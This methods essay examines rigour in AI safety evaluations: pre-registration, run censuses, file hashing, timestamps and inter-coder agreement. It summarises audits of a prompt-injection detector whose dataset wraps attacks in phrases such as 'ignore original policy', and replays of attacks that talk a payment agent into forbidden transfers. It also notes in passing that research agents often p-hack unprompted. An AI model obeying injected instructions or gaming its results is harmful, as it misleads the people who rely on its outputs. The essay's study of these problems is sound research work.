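Before collecting data, Gringras registered four hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rubrics, the categories of choices for the curve, and a margin of two percentage points within which two safety rates would count as equivalent. The paper lists nine departures from this plan. One is the refusal grader, now marked as resolved because the October version uses the registered judge. A reader of the earlier version could compare it with the registration and see that a keyword program had replaced that judge.

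The October version also shows that a data census can change results substantially. The March version reported that all three scaffolds improved resistance to sycophancy, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The October version excluded the 2,000 responses from the wrong Gemini model and reported gains of 0.3, 2.1 and 0.4 points, of which only the critic's 2.1 was significant. Other parts of the analysis also changed between the versions, so the exclusions may not explain the whole difference.

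Gringras also writes that pre-registration hardly exists in AI safety evaluation. The paper gives no count, so the claim rests on the author's knowledge of the field. It may well be right, but testing it would require a defined list of evaluations and a rule for what counts as pre-registration. The closest figure in the paper is for a different practice. An audit that Gringras co-wrote found that 18.4% of 4,766 academic papers evaluating language models stated when the evaluation was run.

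### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) reject specification curves as a protection against p-hacking because a result that is stable across a hand-picked set of specifications may still fail outside it. Gringras's main curve, which varies three of 29 choices, is open to this objection.

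They are concerned with research in which a language model labels the data, as when a model judge codes transcripts. Ordinary registration gives weak protection there because an analyst can try fifty prompts on the available model, register the one that gives the desired answer, and then follow the plan exactly. Committing to an unreleased model prevents this because nobody can try prompts on it yet, just as a clinical trial's data do not exist when the investigators file their plan.

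Under this protocol, researchers finalize the procedure using current models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the analysis on the first model released afterward that meets the rule. The registration must specify the prompts, the model settings, the treatment of invalid outputs and the statistical test. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release, since otherwise the researchers could pass over a model that gave an unwelcome result.

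Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, a model sorts 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so none should be AI-generated. In the second, a model reads food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories in each pair. Nobody had tried to change the participants' diets, and the later day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs.

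They then played a researcher who wants to find an effect, using 11 configurations that varied the wording, the examples, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. One prompt, for example, suggested that polished or generic writing could be a sign of AI. A configuration "hacked" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. (The word has nothing to do with computer security here.)

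The team ran all 11 configurations on 14 existing models and registered its plan on 25 March 2026. Six eligible models came out afterwards. The first, Grok 4.20, was released on 31 March and served as the confirmatory test. The other five were exploratory follow-ups. For each hack, the team tested whether the same configuration would also hack the next model.

| Transitions between models | Hacks | Did not carry over |
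|---|---|---|
| Among the 14 earlier models | 47 | 33 (70%) |
| Registered test, GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20 | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Among the later models | 13 | 10 (77%) |

The paper pools these periods and reports the tasks separately. In its results, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed to carry over for the reviews, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. The split by period comes from recounting the paper's published results. The earlier pattern held on the new models, but seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the cases are treated as independent, they are compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 97%.

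Chance accounts for much of the pattern in the diaries. A model that picked days at random would choose the later one in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its "hacks" would fail on the next try. The observed failure rate was 72.7%. In the published table, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24%) cross the threshold. A configuration that had just hacked one model hacked the next in 27% of cases, which is close to that overall rate, so an earlier success was almost no help in predicting the next result.

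For the reviews, 12% of results crossed the threshold, yet 26% of hacks recurred. Some of those hacks seem to push models in the same direction. On three consecutive releases, giving the model ten reviews at once produced an AI rate of 3% (Gemini 3 Flash), 3% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 13% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The protocol is therefore better at removing lucky results than at removing a bias that several models share.

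Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold so that small shifts would be visible. A conventional one-sided test on the diaries would require 59%. They report that the protocol still worked well at other thresholds, except very low ones, and that it blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher registered the most promising configuration instead of a random one. With models from a single provider, it blocked at least half, though the numbers were small. They also resampled the diaries to create real effects of known size, and the next model detected these about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

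Waiting for a newer model, without registering anything, would not reliably prevent hacking. Four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a determined researcher would try more than 11. The protection comes from giving up the search through configurations. This does not make the model's labels accurate, and a configuration can even produce a false effect for the first time on the new model. The prompt with worked examples gave 51% on GPT 5.4 and 58% on Grok 4.20.

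Researchers must wait for the next eligible model, and the median wait was 10.3 days for someone registering on a random day during the study period. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that worked, which is a weakness of registration in general. Registries try to limit this by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a set period.

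A team re-analysing stored transcripts can register its codebook as a prompt and have the next eligible model apply it. This can give a clean test of the coder but not of the data, because a team that has already read the transcripts can still write definitions that favour one answer, and an accurate new judge would apply them faithfully. The experiment also covers only two-way labels, with 100 items per task, so a codebook with six outcome classes may transfer between models better or worse than these prompts did.

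### When is an attack detected?

A scoring convention can affect results as much as the choice of grader. In *CASCADE*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe a layered defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. In April they reported that the system caught 61.05% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.06% of harmless inputs. They later audited the evaluation record by record, with new runs on 29 August over a frozen set of 5,000 records, 3,479 labelled malicious and 1,521 labelled benign. They found that the April figures match, to within a hundredth of a percentage point, those of the system's rule engine running alone, which looks for suspicious phrases.

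The full pipeline can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. Published detection rates are based on only two outcomes, so the analyst has to decide whether to count a referral as a detection.

| Configuration | What counts as a detection | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | Blocked (it never refers) | 61.05% | 6.05% | 0 |
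| Pipeline without a review model | Blocked or referred | 94.77% | 11.70% | 3,424 |
| Pipeline without a review model | Blocked only | 0.80% | 1.51% | 3,424 |
| Pipeline with a review model | Blocked or referred | 94.77% | 11.70% | 1,932 |
| Pipeline with a review model | Blocked only | 42.28% | 4.73% | 1,932 |

Without the review model, the same run detects nearly all attacks if referrals to a person count as detections, and almost none if they do not. The pipeline blocked only 51 inputs and referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person, which few organisations could staff. Both results are accurate, so an author could count referrals to report a high detection rate or leave them out to report a low false-positive rate. Combining the 94.77% detection rate from the first convention with the 1.51% false-positive rate from the second would be misleading, because neither convention produces both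 figures.

Adding the review model, a local copy of Llama 3, moved 1,492 inputs from "referred" to "blocked". If referrals count as detections, the results are identical with and without the model, so the most commonly reported figures would not show its effect. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the number of inputs in each final state next to the detection rates, which is the same remedy as recording partial successes separately.

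The individual records also show why the pipeline blocked certain inputs. When it ran without the review model, 24 of its 51 blocks fell among the first 48 inputs, while a component that sets the thresholds was still warming up. Twelve of those 24 texts appear again later in the set, where the pipeline only referred them. The other 27 blocks came from a filter meant for the model's output. Here the filter received the first 100 characters of the input instead, and it reacted mostly to words such as "password". Of those 27 inputs, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. These 23 account for the entire false-positive rate of 1.51%, so the rate reflects the filter's word list rather than the detector.

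### Where the 5,000 records came from

The April version presented 98% of the set as real data, enlarged by oversampling. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced the origin of each record and found that 3,281 consisted of fixed wrapper text around another text. In 3,240 of these, the inner text was a copy of another record in the set. Grouping each text with its copies left at most 1,286 independent units.

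The wrappers also revealed the labels of the texts inside them. Four appeared only around malicious texts, and each contained attack language, such as "ignore original policy". The fifth was neutral and appeared only around benign texts. A rule that checks only for the four malicious wrappers catches 72.84% of attacks with no false positives. It beats the 93-pattern rule engine on this set.

The audit compared the pipeline's decisions on the many texts that appear both alone and in a wrapper. The pipeline flagged 21.15% of benign texts when they appeared alone and 3.21% when they were wrapped. For malicious texts, the rate rose from 86.00% to 97.99%. The wrapper therefore made the pipeline look better on both measures. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline detected 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of harmless inputs, nearly twice the overall false-positive rate.

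The effect of overlap with the detector's own reference texts was harder to see. The pipeline compares each input with 561 known examples, 412 of which also appear in the test set. Among unwrapped attacks, it caught 92.41% of those shared with the reference set and 83.18% of the rest. Removing the shared records still slightly improved the overall results, because most of those records were unwrapped and so among the hardest to classify.

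A census that lists only "included" or "excluded" would not have shown any of this. For security datasets, it also needs columns for each record's origin and for the record it derives from, if any. The labels also need checking, because the authors had copied them from the sources without re-coding them. When the authors read eight of the pipeline's false positives, they found that one was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, wrongly labelled benign.

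The audit covers one system and one dataset. The developers had built the detector using the same records, so even the rates on unwrapped texts may be too favourable. The audit included no competing detector, so the results cannot show whether other defences depend as heavily on how their authors count referrals.

### How often do researchers use this freedom?

Each of these studies measures how far a result could move if someone made a different scoring choice, not whether researchers make such choices to get the results they want. The measured range also depends on which alternatives the authors thought to include. The opportunistic researcher in Thomas and colleagues is hypothetical. Gringras's keyword grader and the April figures for CASCADE are real cases of choices that changed the results, but nothing in either paper suggests that the authors made them for that reason. Authors who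 publish corrections to their own work are also unlikely to be typical.

Measuring how often this happens would require a record of what researchers planned or tried, to compare with what they published. Medicine has some of this record in its trial registries, which Mathieu and colleagues used to find late registrations. AI security has few registrations to check. Automated research may be easier to study, because software agents can log every analysis they run. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that such agents often p-hack without being told to, but this does not give a rate for human security teams.

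## How a lock is built, dated and versioned

Readers can check a published count against its plan only if the plan has been kept unaltered and someone other than the analyst can confirm its date. For the 400 stored runs against models A and B, the analyst would list every run with its status, freeze the codebook, scripts and prompts, and compute a fingerprint of each file. The analyst would then deposit the fingerprints with an outside party and label the whole set version 1. After that, the analyst would log any change and state which version each published figure comes from.

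### Listing every item

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks from a public competition in which people tried to talk an AI payment agent into sending money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke dropped 372 empty attempts and 7 that contained personal information from the original 4,750, leaving 4,371. Uchibeke planned to send each to 14 models, as a final message alone and as a full conversation, with and without a software check on payments. Of the 244,776 planned evaluations (4,371 × 14 × 2 × 2), 225,964 finished.

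The paper explains most of the 18,812 missing evaluations. It reports 5,395 errors, and another 8,742 are missing because two models never ran the full conversations with the payment check on. A third model ran only some of these conversations. Even if it completed only the 260 that the paper mentions, the stated reasons account for 18,248 evaluations and leave at least 564 unexplained. Readers would have to check the released data, which include counts for each combination of model and condition. In any census, the eligible items minus those excluded for a stated reason should equal the items analysed.

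Some items need a rule for counting them as well as a label. Providers' filters blocked 582 evaluations before the model saw the prompt, 538 of them for GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke counted these as evaluations without a transfer and kept them in the denominator.

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models as agents on 24 everyday, office and technical tasks. They list 1,080 runs and distinguish completed failures from infrastructure breakdowns, runs that never started and measures that do not apply to the task. A run in which the agent exhausts its budget counts as a failure, not as missing data. If a run still could not be scored after one retry, they planned to report a range, counting the run first as a failure and then as a success, but they never needed to. The same rule would suit model A's 20 crashes.

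A lock also needs a rule for duplicate runs. Eleven of the AGIBenchmark runs took place twice when an operator moved work between rented machines. A table written before the runs determined which copy to keep. In eight of the pairs, the two copies ran under different graphics drivers and produced different outputs. In five of those eight, the score or the record of whether the agent received a correction also differed, so without the table someone could have kept the copy with the more convenient result.

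Software can check the results against a census. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know, accepted a results file only if its question identifiers matched those of the frozen test set. The same check would catch any transcripts that coders had skipped.

### Fingerprinting the files

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual choice in these studies, produces 64 characters regardless of the file's size. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that a codebook hasn't changed since the team hashed it.

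Papers sometimes print only part of the hash. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models should handle conflicting information, gives the first 16 characters for each locked file. This is enough to reveal an accidental change, but it gives less protection against a dishonest author, who could prepare two codebooks in advance and vary the spacing in both until their hashes began with the same 16 characters. This would take roughly 2³² (4.3 billion) variants of each codebook, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Printing all 64 characters would take one more line and raise the number of variants needed to about 2¹²⁸.

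A hash is computed from the exact bytes of a file, so if a program converts the line endings when it saves a codebook, the hash changes even though the text looks the same. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes tools for AI agents that design DNA, avoids this problem by hashing the bytes stored in its code repository.

Redaction also changes the hash. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, published a redacted package of their evidence with its own hash and warned readers not to check it against the older internal hashes. A team that removes names from incident reports would need separate hashes for the originals and the public copies. Outsiders still could not confirm that only the names were removed.

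A hash can also commit a team to information it keeps secret. Suppose a colleague relabels models A and B as "X" and "Y" before coding begins and keeps a key showing which is which. Publishing a hash of the key would stop the colleague from swapping the labels later, but there are only two possible keys, so a coder could hash both to see which matched. Adding a long random string, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) uses salted hashes to commit in advance to the random seed behind its test cases without revealing it.

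### Freezing the software and the coder

SlowLab tests AI agents on a simulated year of greenhouse experiments. Its main run could not start unless 167 files matched their locked hashes. The software also checked six prompts, the method versions, the model and provider identities, the committed seeds and the computing environment.

*The Fly That Stopped* adds a less obvious item: whether a program loads its code once at launch or again at every step. This mattered once, when a code branch moved in the middle of a campaign. Later campaigns ran either from a separate copy of the code fixed at the locked version or during a ban on new commits.

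When a language model does the coding, the lock has to identify the model. This is straightforward for open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues, for example, checked a hash of each model's weights before its first run. For a hosted model, the analyst usually has only a name and a settings record. Ding and Feng confirmed from their records that the planned model and provider had served all 21,134 calls, but a provider can change the model behind a name without outsiders knowing.

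The prompt needs its own hash because its version label can stay the same when the text changes. Zhao and Zhao used language models to grade stored responses, and two versions of their grading software carried the same rubric label, "pai-model-judge-v2". When they compared the two versions' full prompts for 768 responses, none matched exactly. In 744 of them, the phrase "identity and constraint requirements" had become "substantive and constraint requirements", and the other 24 had a new rubric for arithmetic questions. Before a later round of grading, they hashed all 768 prompts, and they confirmed that every prompt they sent matched its hash.

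### Proving the date

A hash does not show when it was computed, so a team could write its codebook after coding the transcripts, hash it and claim the file was months old.

Many researchers rely on Git, a system that saves successive states of a project as "commits". Each commit has a date, which by default comes from the author's own computer and which the author can set to anything. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) treats the Git timestamp as an "immutable mark" that its plans came before its pilot experiments. The plans' file names give the date as 14 May 2026, and the pilots ran that evening. The claim may well be true, but it depends on the order of events within a single day, which a private commit cannot prove.

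Git makes selective changes harder. Each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the project's files and the previous commit's identifier, so altering an old commit changes every later identifier. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes an automated research system for finance that uses the same idea in its log of trials and decisions. Editing, removing or reordering an entry breaks the chain and stops the campaign. But someone who controls the whole chain can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. Such tampering is detectable only if an outsider holds one of the original later hashes.

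| Method | Who confirms the date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Private commit | Only the author | The author can change the date and rebuild the history |
| Commit uploaded to a public server | The hosting company, and anyone who made a copy | The owner may be able to overwrite or delete it |
| Signed timestamp (the RFC 3161 standard) | A timestamp authority, which signs the hash and the time | Readers have to trust the authority, and the plan can stay secret |
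| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin blockchain, where servers record batches of hashes | The time is accurate only to within hours, and the plan can stay secret |
| Public registry | The registry, which stores the plan itself | The plan may be vague, or hidden until an embargo ends |

Otterson (*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, 2026) uploaded the plan for a second experiment to a public repository before writing the program to run it. Otterson notes that this is weaker than registering the plan with a third-party service.

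*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how a theory's written format affects the code a language model builds from it, used stronger evidence of when its plan was fixed. The team timestamped the plan using RFC 3161 and three OpenTimestamps servers before randomly assigning conditions. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash with one command and compare the dates. The timestamped text describes the study as "Pre-execution" and states that it contains no results. Both statements are now false, but the team reprints them because any correction would change the hash.

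Even a perfect timestamp proves only that a plan existed by a certain date. As with private registrations, an analyst could timestamp a strict codebook and a lenient one, then publish whichever made model A look safer.

Publishing the full series of locks makes this harder. *Don't Pick a Winner* lists three locked tests and an amendment, each with its date and partial hash. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists earlier locked rounds alongside those that produced its headline results. In two of its three invented worlds, the earlier round's prompt lacked a paragraph that the team later added. Readers would question a gap in a numbered series, but the numbering would not reveal a secret plan kept outside it.

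### Blocking a run that doesn't match

Otterson studied AI systems that write software tests. The experiment inserts small defects into a program and counts how many the tests catch. Otterson's software blocks any run if the protocol file differs by even one byte from the latest committed copy.

This stops an unrecorded edit just before a run, but an author can still commit a new protocol and then run it. The check therefore mainly ensures that changes are recorded. The first experiment had ten numbered amendments and one more to a prompt template.

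A check also has to be switched on. The study of compression methods included a program to block publication unless a plan predated the final experiment. The paper discloses that when the author checked on 22 September 2026, none of the three settings files the project loads activated this program. The program also kept no record of its runs, so there is no evidence that it ever worked. A simple precaution is to test the check with a deliberate mismatch, as Zhu and colleagues did before collecting data. They tried to start their software with the wrong secret value for assigning hidden conditions, and it blocked the run.

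A lock can also preserve a serious mistake, as it did with Ahmed and Abbas's original grader. Otterson's first experiment compared two AI models as critics, which write extra tests for defects the original tests missed. The critic from a different provider appeared far better than the one from the same provider, with p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. But the software had been cutting off the wordier same-provider model's replies at 16,000 tokens and then rejecting the truncated tests. After the correction and reruns, p was 0.0625, above the registered threshold of 0.05. The automatic checks had missed the problem, which was found in a final review of the finished analysis. A similar error could occur in a re-analysis if the coding model received only the first part of each transcript, and hash checks would not detect it because every hash would still match.

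### Numbering the versions

Any change to the codebook, census or scripts needs a new version number. Ding and Feng kept a series of eight locks.

| Lock | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Before the run | Code, configuration, prompts, model identities, seed commitments and computing environment |
| v2 and v3 | Before any formal scores existed | Analysis code |
| v4 | After v1 | Hashes of the registration documents as they stood at v1 |
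| v5 | Never used | Replaced before use |
| v6 to v8 | For the second part of the run | Files for the corrected run, with a list of changes since v1 |

Ding and Feng added v4 because v1 had omitted the registration documents, so the automatic check would have missed a change to the plan. The omission did little damage because they had uploaded the v1 commit before the run, and its identifier covers the documents as well as the code.

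The last three locks followed a more serious error. After the first part of the run, Ding and Feng found that their software had passed greenhouse settings in the wrong order to a prediction tool and to the numerical method used as the baseline. They reran all 192 baseline campaigns and the affected parts of 26 AI campaigns. The paper reports the original and corrected results side by side. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the three models, trailed the baseline by €1.43 per square metre (p = 0.29) before the correction and by €3.99 (p < 0.001) after it.

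The authors made the correction after seeing the original results, and it strengthened the paper's main finding, so readers might reasonably be suspicious. But they can see both sets of numbers, the cause of the error and the files that changed.

### Combining results from different versions

Zhu and colleagues required a documented reason and a new lock for any change to the code after the freeze, and they prohibited pooling results from different locks. They never had to apply these rules because they did not change the code after freezing it on 21 November 2026.

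Ding and Feng combined records made under different locks. They kept everything the error had not affected and required the new prompts to be identical to the old ones. For each affected AI campaign, they replayed the recorded conversation up to the error, checked every outgoing message byte for byte, and made new calls from there. This was a sensible way to save work, though they acknowledge that a provider may have changed a model in the meantime.

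A coding study can usually follow the stricter rule. If the team changes its definition of partial success halfway through the 400 transcripts, it can recode the earlier ones under the new definition. Otherwise, the resulting rate would combine transcripts coded under two different codebooks. The team should keep the old codes so that readers can see how much the change mattered.

### Logging corrections

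Zhu and colleagues corrected their results without altering the locked scorer. They had an AI coding assistant write a second scorer from the written task descriptions. It disagreed with the original on 12 individual process and evidence scores. In nine cases the new scorer had misread the description, and in the other three the original had been too lenient. The team left the original scorer unchanged, corrected those three scores in the analysis and listed the corrections. One model's score for supporting its answers with evidence fell from 23 to 22 of 24 tasks.

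*The Fly That Stopped* applies the same principle to the analysis program. The program runs once on the raw data, and the study keeps the output even if it is malformed. In one campaign, the program still expected ten test targets after the study had excluded two, so it returned the verdict "incomplete_pairs". The author kept that output and recorded the ruling on the remaining eight targets separately. The paper also reports that the preserved output contains a p-value, although the campaign's written record states that there was none. Repairing and rerunning the program would have hidden both problems. A team can reduce the risk of malformed output by testing its script on invented data with some items missing, which would also show whether the script runs at all.

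An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits, is also useful for decisions about retries. In the first experiment, Otterson tried one combination of program and AI critic five times. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson wrote in the log that the result would count as missing if it also failed. It did, and the paper reports the result as missing. The rule prevented Otterson from retrying until a usable number appeared.

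### Linking each figure to its version

PEN-STACK includes a table of ten claims, each with its verdict, the file that specified the analysis and that file's full hash. Two of the claims, a pass and a null result, come from the same specification. The project has 120 locked files in 80 locks. A script confirms that 116 still match, and the documentation lists the other four under a lock that the team has replaced.

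Uchibeke links the payment results to a frozen snapshot named frozen-20260910T1230Z, after the date and time in UTC. The public data differ slightly from the snapshot because the terms of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, prevented the release of that model's transcripts. A recount from the public data gives 34 fewer successful payments than the paper reports for the three levels that permit payments only to approved recipients, and 390 fewer for the level that permits none. The paper discloses these differences and explains the reason. The public data still include every payment request and every forbidden transfer, so the main results reproduce exactly.

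Five other quantities require the private snapshot, and the analysis script marks their tables as unavailable rather than printing figures that differ from the paper's. The paper seems inconsistent about one of them, agreement between the two AI judges, which it lists both as requiring the private data and as checkable from the public release.

Researchers also need to state which outcome each figure counts. Each of Uchibeke's rows records payment requests, successful payments and forbidden transfers separately. At one policy level, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of evaluations without the payment check, but money went to a forbidden recipient in only 25 of 34,972 evaluations (0.07%). Most of the requests were for payments to recipients the policy allowed. Both figures come from the same version of the data, so readers could not tell from the version alone which one to compare with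 another study.

### Recording what the team had already seen

Zhao and Zhao use a table to disclose what they had seen before each lock. Their study tests whether AI agents keep an assigned identity, such as a name and a mission, across separate conversations. It has 1,536 responses, 768 from each of two sets of invented profiles. The main stages were as follows.

| Stage | What the authors had seen |
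|---|---|
| Locking the profiles, questions and scoring rules | No responses to this version of the benchmark |
| Locking a new way to install the identity, before the reported runs | Responses from an earlier run of the same version |
| Grading the first 768 responses again with Claude Opus 5 | The original responses and grades |
| Choosing GPT-6 Astra as the main judge | Astra's grades for the first 768 responses |
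| Grading the other 768 with Astra | Their original grades, but none of Astra's |

The authors therefore describe the reported runs as a rerun under frozen rules, not as a first test under a registered plan.

The choice of judge substantially affected the scores. Astra and Claude gave the same grade to 371 of the first 768 responses (48.3%) and were within one step of each other on a five-step scale for 652 (84.9%). Claude's grades averaged 12.5 percentage points lower. Both judges graded the same responses, so the difference comes entirely from the grading. There were no human grades to check either judge against, so the comparison cannot show which was more accurate. But readers know that the authors picked Astra after seeing its grades, and they can use Claude's grades as a check.

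Zhu and colleagues give a similar history of their analysis plan. They recorded the main outcomes and comparisons on 13 November, before the freeze. They wrote the full analysis section on 24 November, after the coordinator had seen summary scores for ten of the 15 models, and chose the figures once all the scores were available. Readers can use a timestamp to check when a team made such a disclosure, but not whether the disclosure is complete.

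## Audits of published evaluations coded under a frozen codebook

A locked codebook can still contain rules that only the team that wrote them can apply. Audits of published documents are a good way to check for this, because outsiders can code the same pages again. Three audits from 2026 coded system cards, research papers and safety policies, and all three published enough detail to show where the coding went wrong.

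### What evaluators disclose about contamination

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) examined what published evaluations disclose about contamination, meaning any way a model could reach the answers without using the ability under test. Contamination is direct when the training data contained the test items themselves, and derivative when it contained the source documents for those items. It is temporal when the model has trained on later events that give away the answer, and distributional when the items are new but follow such a familiar template that the model can skip the intended reasoning. A model can also acquire answers during the test, for instance by searching the web or finding a solution file in its working environment. This last type matters most for security tests, where the agents have tools.

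The codebook has a variable for each type of contamination. Three others record whether the document gives results by subgroup, describes the elicitation budget (the harness, number of attempts and compute behind the score), and states whether anyone can regenerate the test from a published procedure.

The registered list had 50 documents. It included every system card and third-party evaluation report that qualified within a set period, plus 20 benchmark papers drawn from the 135 that passed a title filter. A rule fixed before coding then cut the list to 41 documents: 12 system cards, 9 third-party reports and 20 benchmark papers. The nine documents removed were all system cards or third-party reports, so the coded set no longer covers every qualifying document in those groups.

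Later exclusions mean that different results have different denominators.

| Documents | Number | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Registered list | 50 | Starting point |
| After the cut | 41 | Coding |
| Included after adjudication | 38 | Most disclosure rates |
| Included by both coders | 35 | Finding disputed codes |
| Included by both coders, without the pilot | 29 | Agreement between coders |
| Included, and the model could reach information outside its weights | 21 | Disclosure rate for acquired contamination |

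Two coders independently applied a manual that neither had helped design. A system card can report fifty evaluations, so they coded the one with the first capability score in the body text, even if the document described a later evaluation more fully. They searched for listed terms and scored each variable 2 (fully stated), 1 (mentioned without the required detail), 0 (absent) or NA (cannot apply). They recorded a page reference for every 1 or 2.

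In the manual's worked example, a system card reports accuracy by subject on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and says that the scores came from a "standard internal evaluation stack". It gets a 2 for subgroup results but only a 1 for elicitation, because readers cannot look up an unnamed harness. Under other rules, a bare assurance that a test is uncontaminated gets a 1 for direct contamination and nothing for other types of contamination. Releasing the test items does not make a test count as regenerable, because regenerating it requires the procedure that produced them.

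Even the rule for choosing an evaluation allowed disagreement. The coders named the same benchmark in only 25 of the 35 documents they both included. In the other ten they coded different evaluations, which probably lowered their agreement on the variables too.

### How kappa works

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same code. This can mislead when one code is very common, since two people who almost always write "absent" will usually match. Kappa corrects for this:

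kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each used every code as often as they actually did, but assigned the codes to documents at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Angulo and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives half credit when one coder chooses a 1 and the other a 0 or a 2. A 0 against a 2 gets no credit, and neither does NA against any other code. Across all eight variables, observed agreement was 0.759 and expected agreement was 0.554:

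(0.759 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) = 0.46

This calculation pools the variables, as if all the codes came from one long list. When the authors calculated expected agreement for each variable separately and took the average, it rose to 0.693. Observed agreement stayed at 0.759:

(0.759 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) = 0.21

The coders did equally well in both calculations, so the higher figure comes entirely from pooling.

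Pooling features before calculating kappa can make coders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two coders know that one feature appears in 90% of documents and another in 10%, and they guess at random at those rates. On each feature they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is exactly the expected agreement, so kappa is 0. If the two features are pooled, "present" and "absent" each make up half of the codes. Expected agreement drops to 50%, and kappa becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. The increase comes entirely from the coders knowing which feature is common, since they cannot tell which documents contain it.

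For this reason, Angulo and colleagues treat the separate figures as their result. They had registered only those figures, and they label the pooled figure an unregistered addition. The table gives their results for the 29 documents outside the pilot, along with AC2, a second measure of agreement. The last column uses the adjudicated codes and also includes the pilot documents.

| Variable | Same code | Kappa | AC2 | Documents with full disclosure |
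|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 39% |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 13% |
| Direct contamination | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 5% |
| Derivative contamination | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Temporal contamination | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Distributional contamination | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 | 8% |
| Acquired contamination | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Regeneration | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 11% |

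The authors compare these kappas with a ceiling of 0.84, which is one coder's agreement with their own earlier codes on five documents. The plan required both coders to do this test, but only one did. Five documents are too few for a stable figure on each variable, so the 0.84 probably pools all eight variables. If it does, 0.46 is the fairer figure to compare it with, and the gap is still large.

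### When one code is rare

Kappa can fall to zero or below even when coders agree on most documents. Suppose two coders check 100 documents for a rare feature. Both mark it absent in 90, and each marks it present in five that the other marks absent. They agree on 90% of documents, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is slightly negative.

AC2, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which is low when one code dominates. In the example, chance agreement under the unweighted version (AC1) is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

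The coders agreed about most documents, as AC1 indicates, but they never agreed that the feature was present, so they have not shown that they can recognise it. The codes for derivative contamination show a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.00 and an AC2 of 0.89. Angulo and colleagues therefore call the coding of derivative, temporal and distributional contamination untested rather than reliable.

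Rarity does not explain the low agreement on the other five variables. The authors had registered a minimum AC2 of 0.6 for such cases. Elicitation, direct contamination and regeneration passed, while subgroup results and acquired contamination failed. The pass for elicitation is generous, because AC2 reached 0.63 only with half credit for near misses. The coders gave the same code to fewer than half of the documents, so a team that needs exact codes would want a stricter test.

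Much of the disagreement between coders seems to have come from the rule for deciding what counts as enough detail. In an unregistered analysis, merging "mentioned" with "fully stated" raised the pooled kappa from 0.46 to 0.56, while merging "mentioned" with "absent" raised it only to 0.49. The coders often agreed that a document said something about a topic but not on whether it said enough. Deciding when a partly successful attack counts as a success involves the same difficulty.

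### Pilot coding and three codebook versions

A pilot lets coders find bad rules before those rules affect the main results. Here, both coders applied version 1.4 of the codebook to nine documents and discussed their disagreements. The authors drafted version 1.5 during these discussions but replaced it with version 1.6 before anyone used it. Version 1.6 tightened five rules that the pilot had shown to be faulty, and the authors froze it before the coders opened any of the remaining documents.

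The coders had already discussed their disagreements on the pilot documents, so those documents cannot fairly test agreement. The main kappa figures exclude them, but the disclosure rates include them. The registration required the coders to recode all nine under the new version. They did not, for lack of time and money, though this would have meant at most 72 codes per coder. As a result, eight of the 38 documents behind the disclosure rates were coded under version 1.4 and the other 30 under version 1.6.

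Leaving out the pilot changes the conclusions for only one of the eight variables, acquired contamination. Its 5% rate comes from one document out of 21, a third-party report from the pilot. One coder had excluded that report from the study, so its code comes from the other coder alone, under the old rules. Without the pilot, the rate is 0%.

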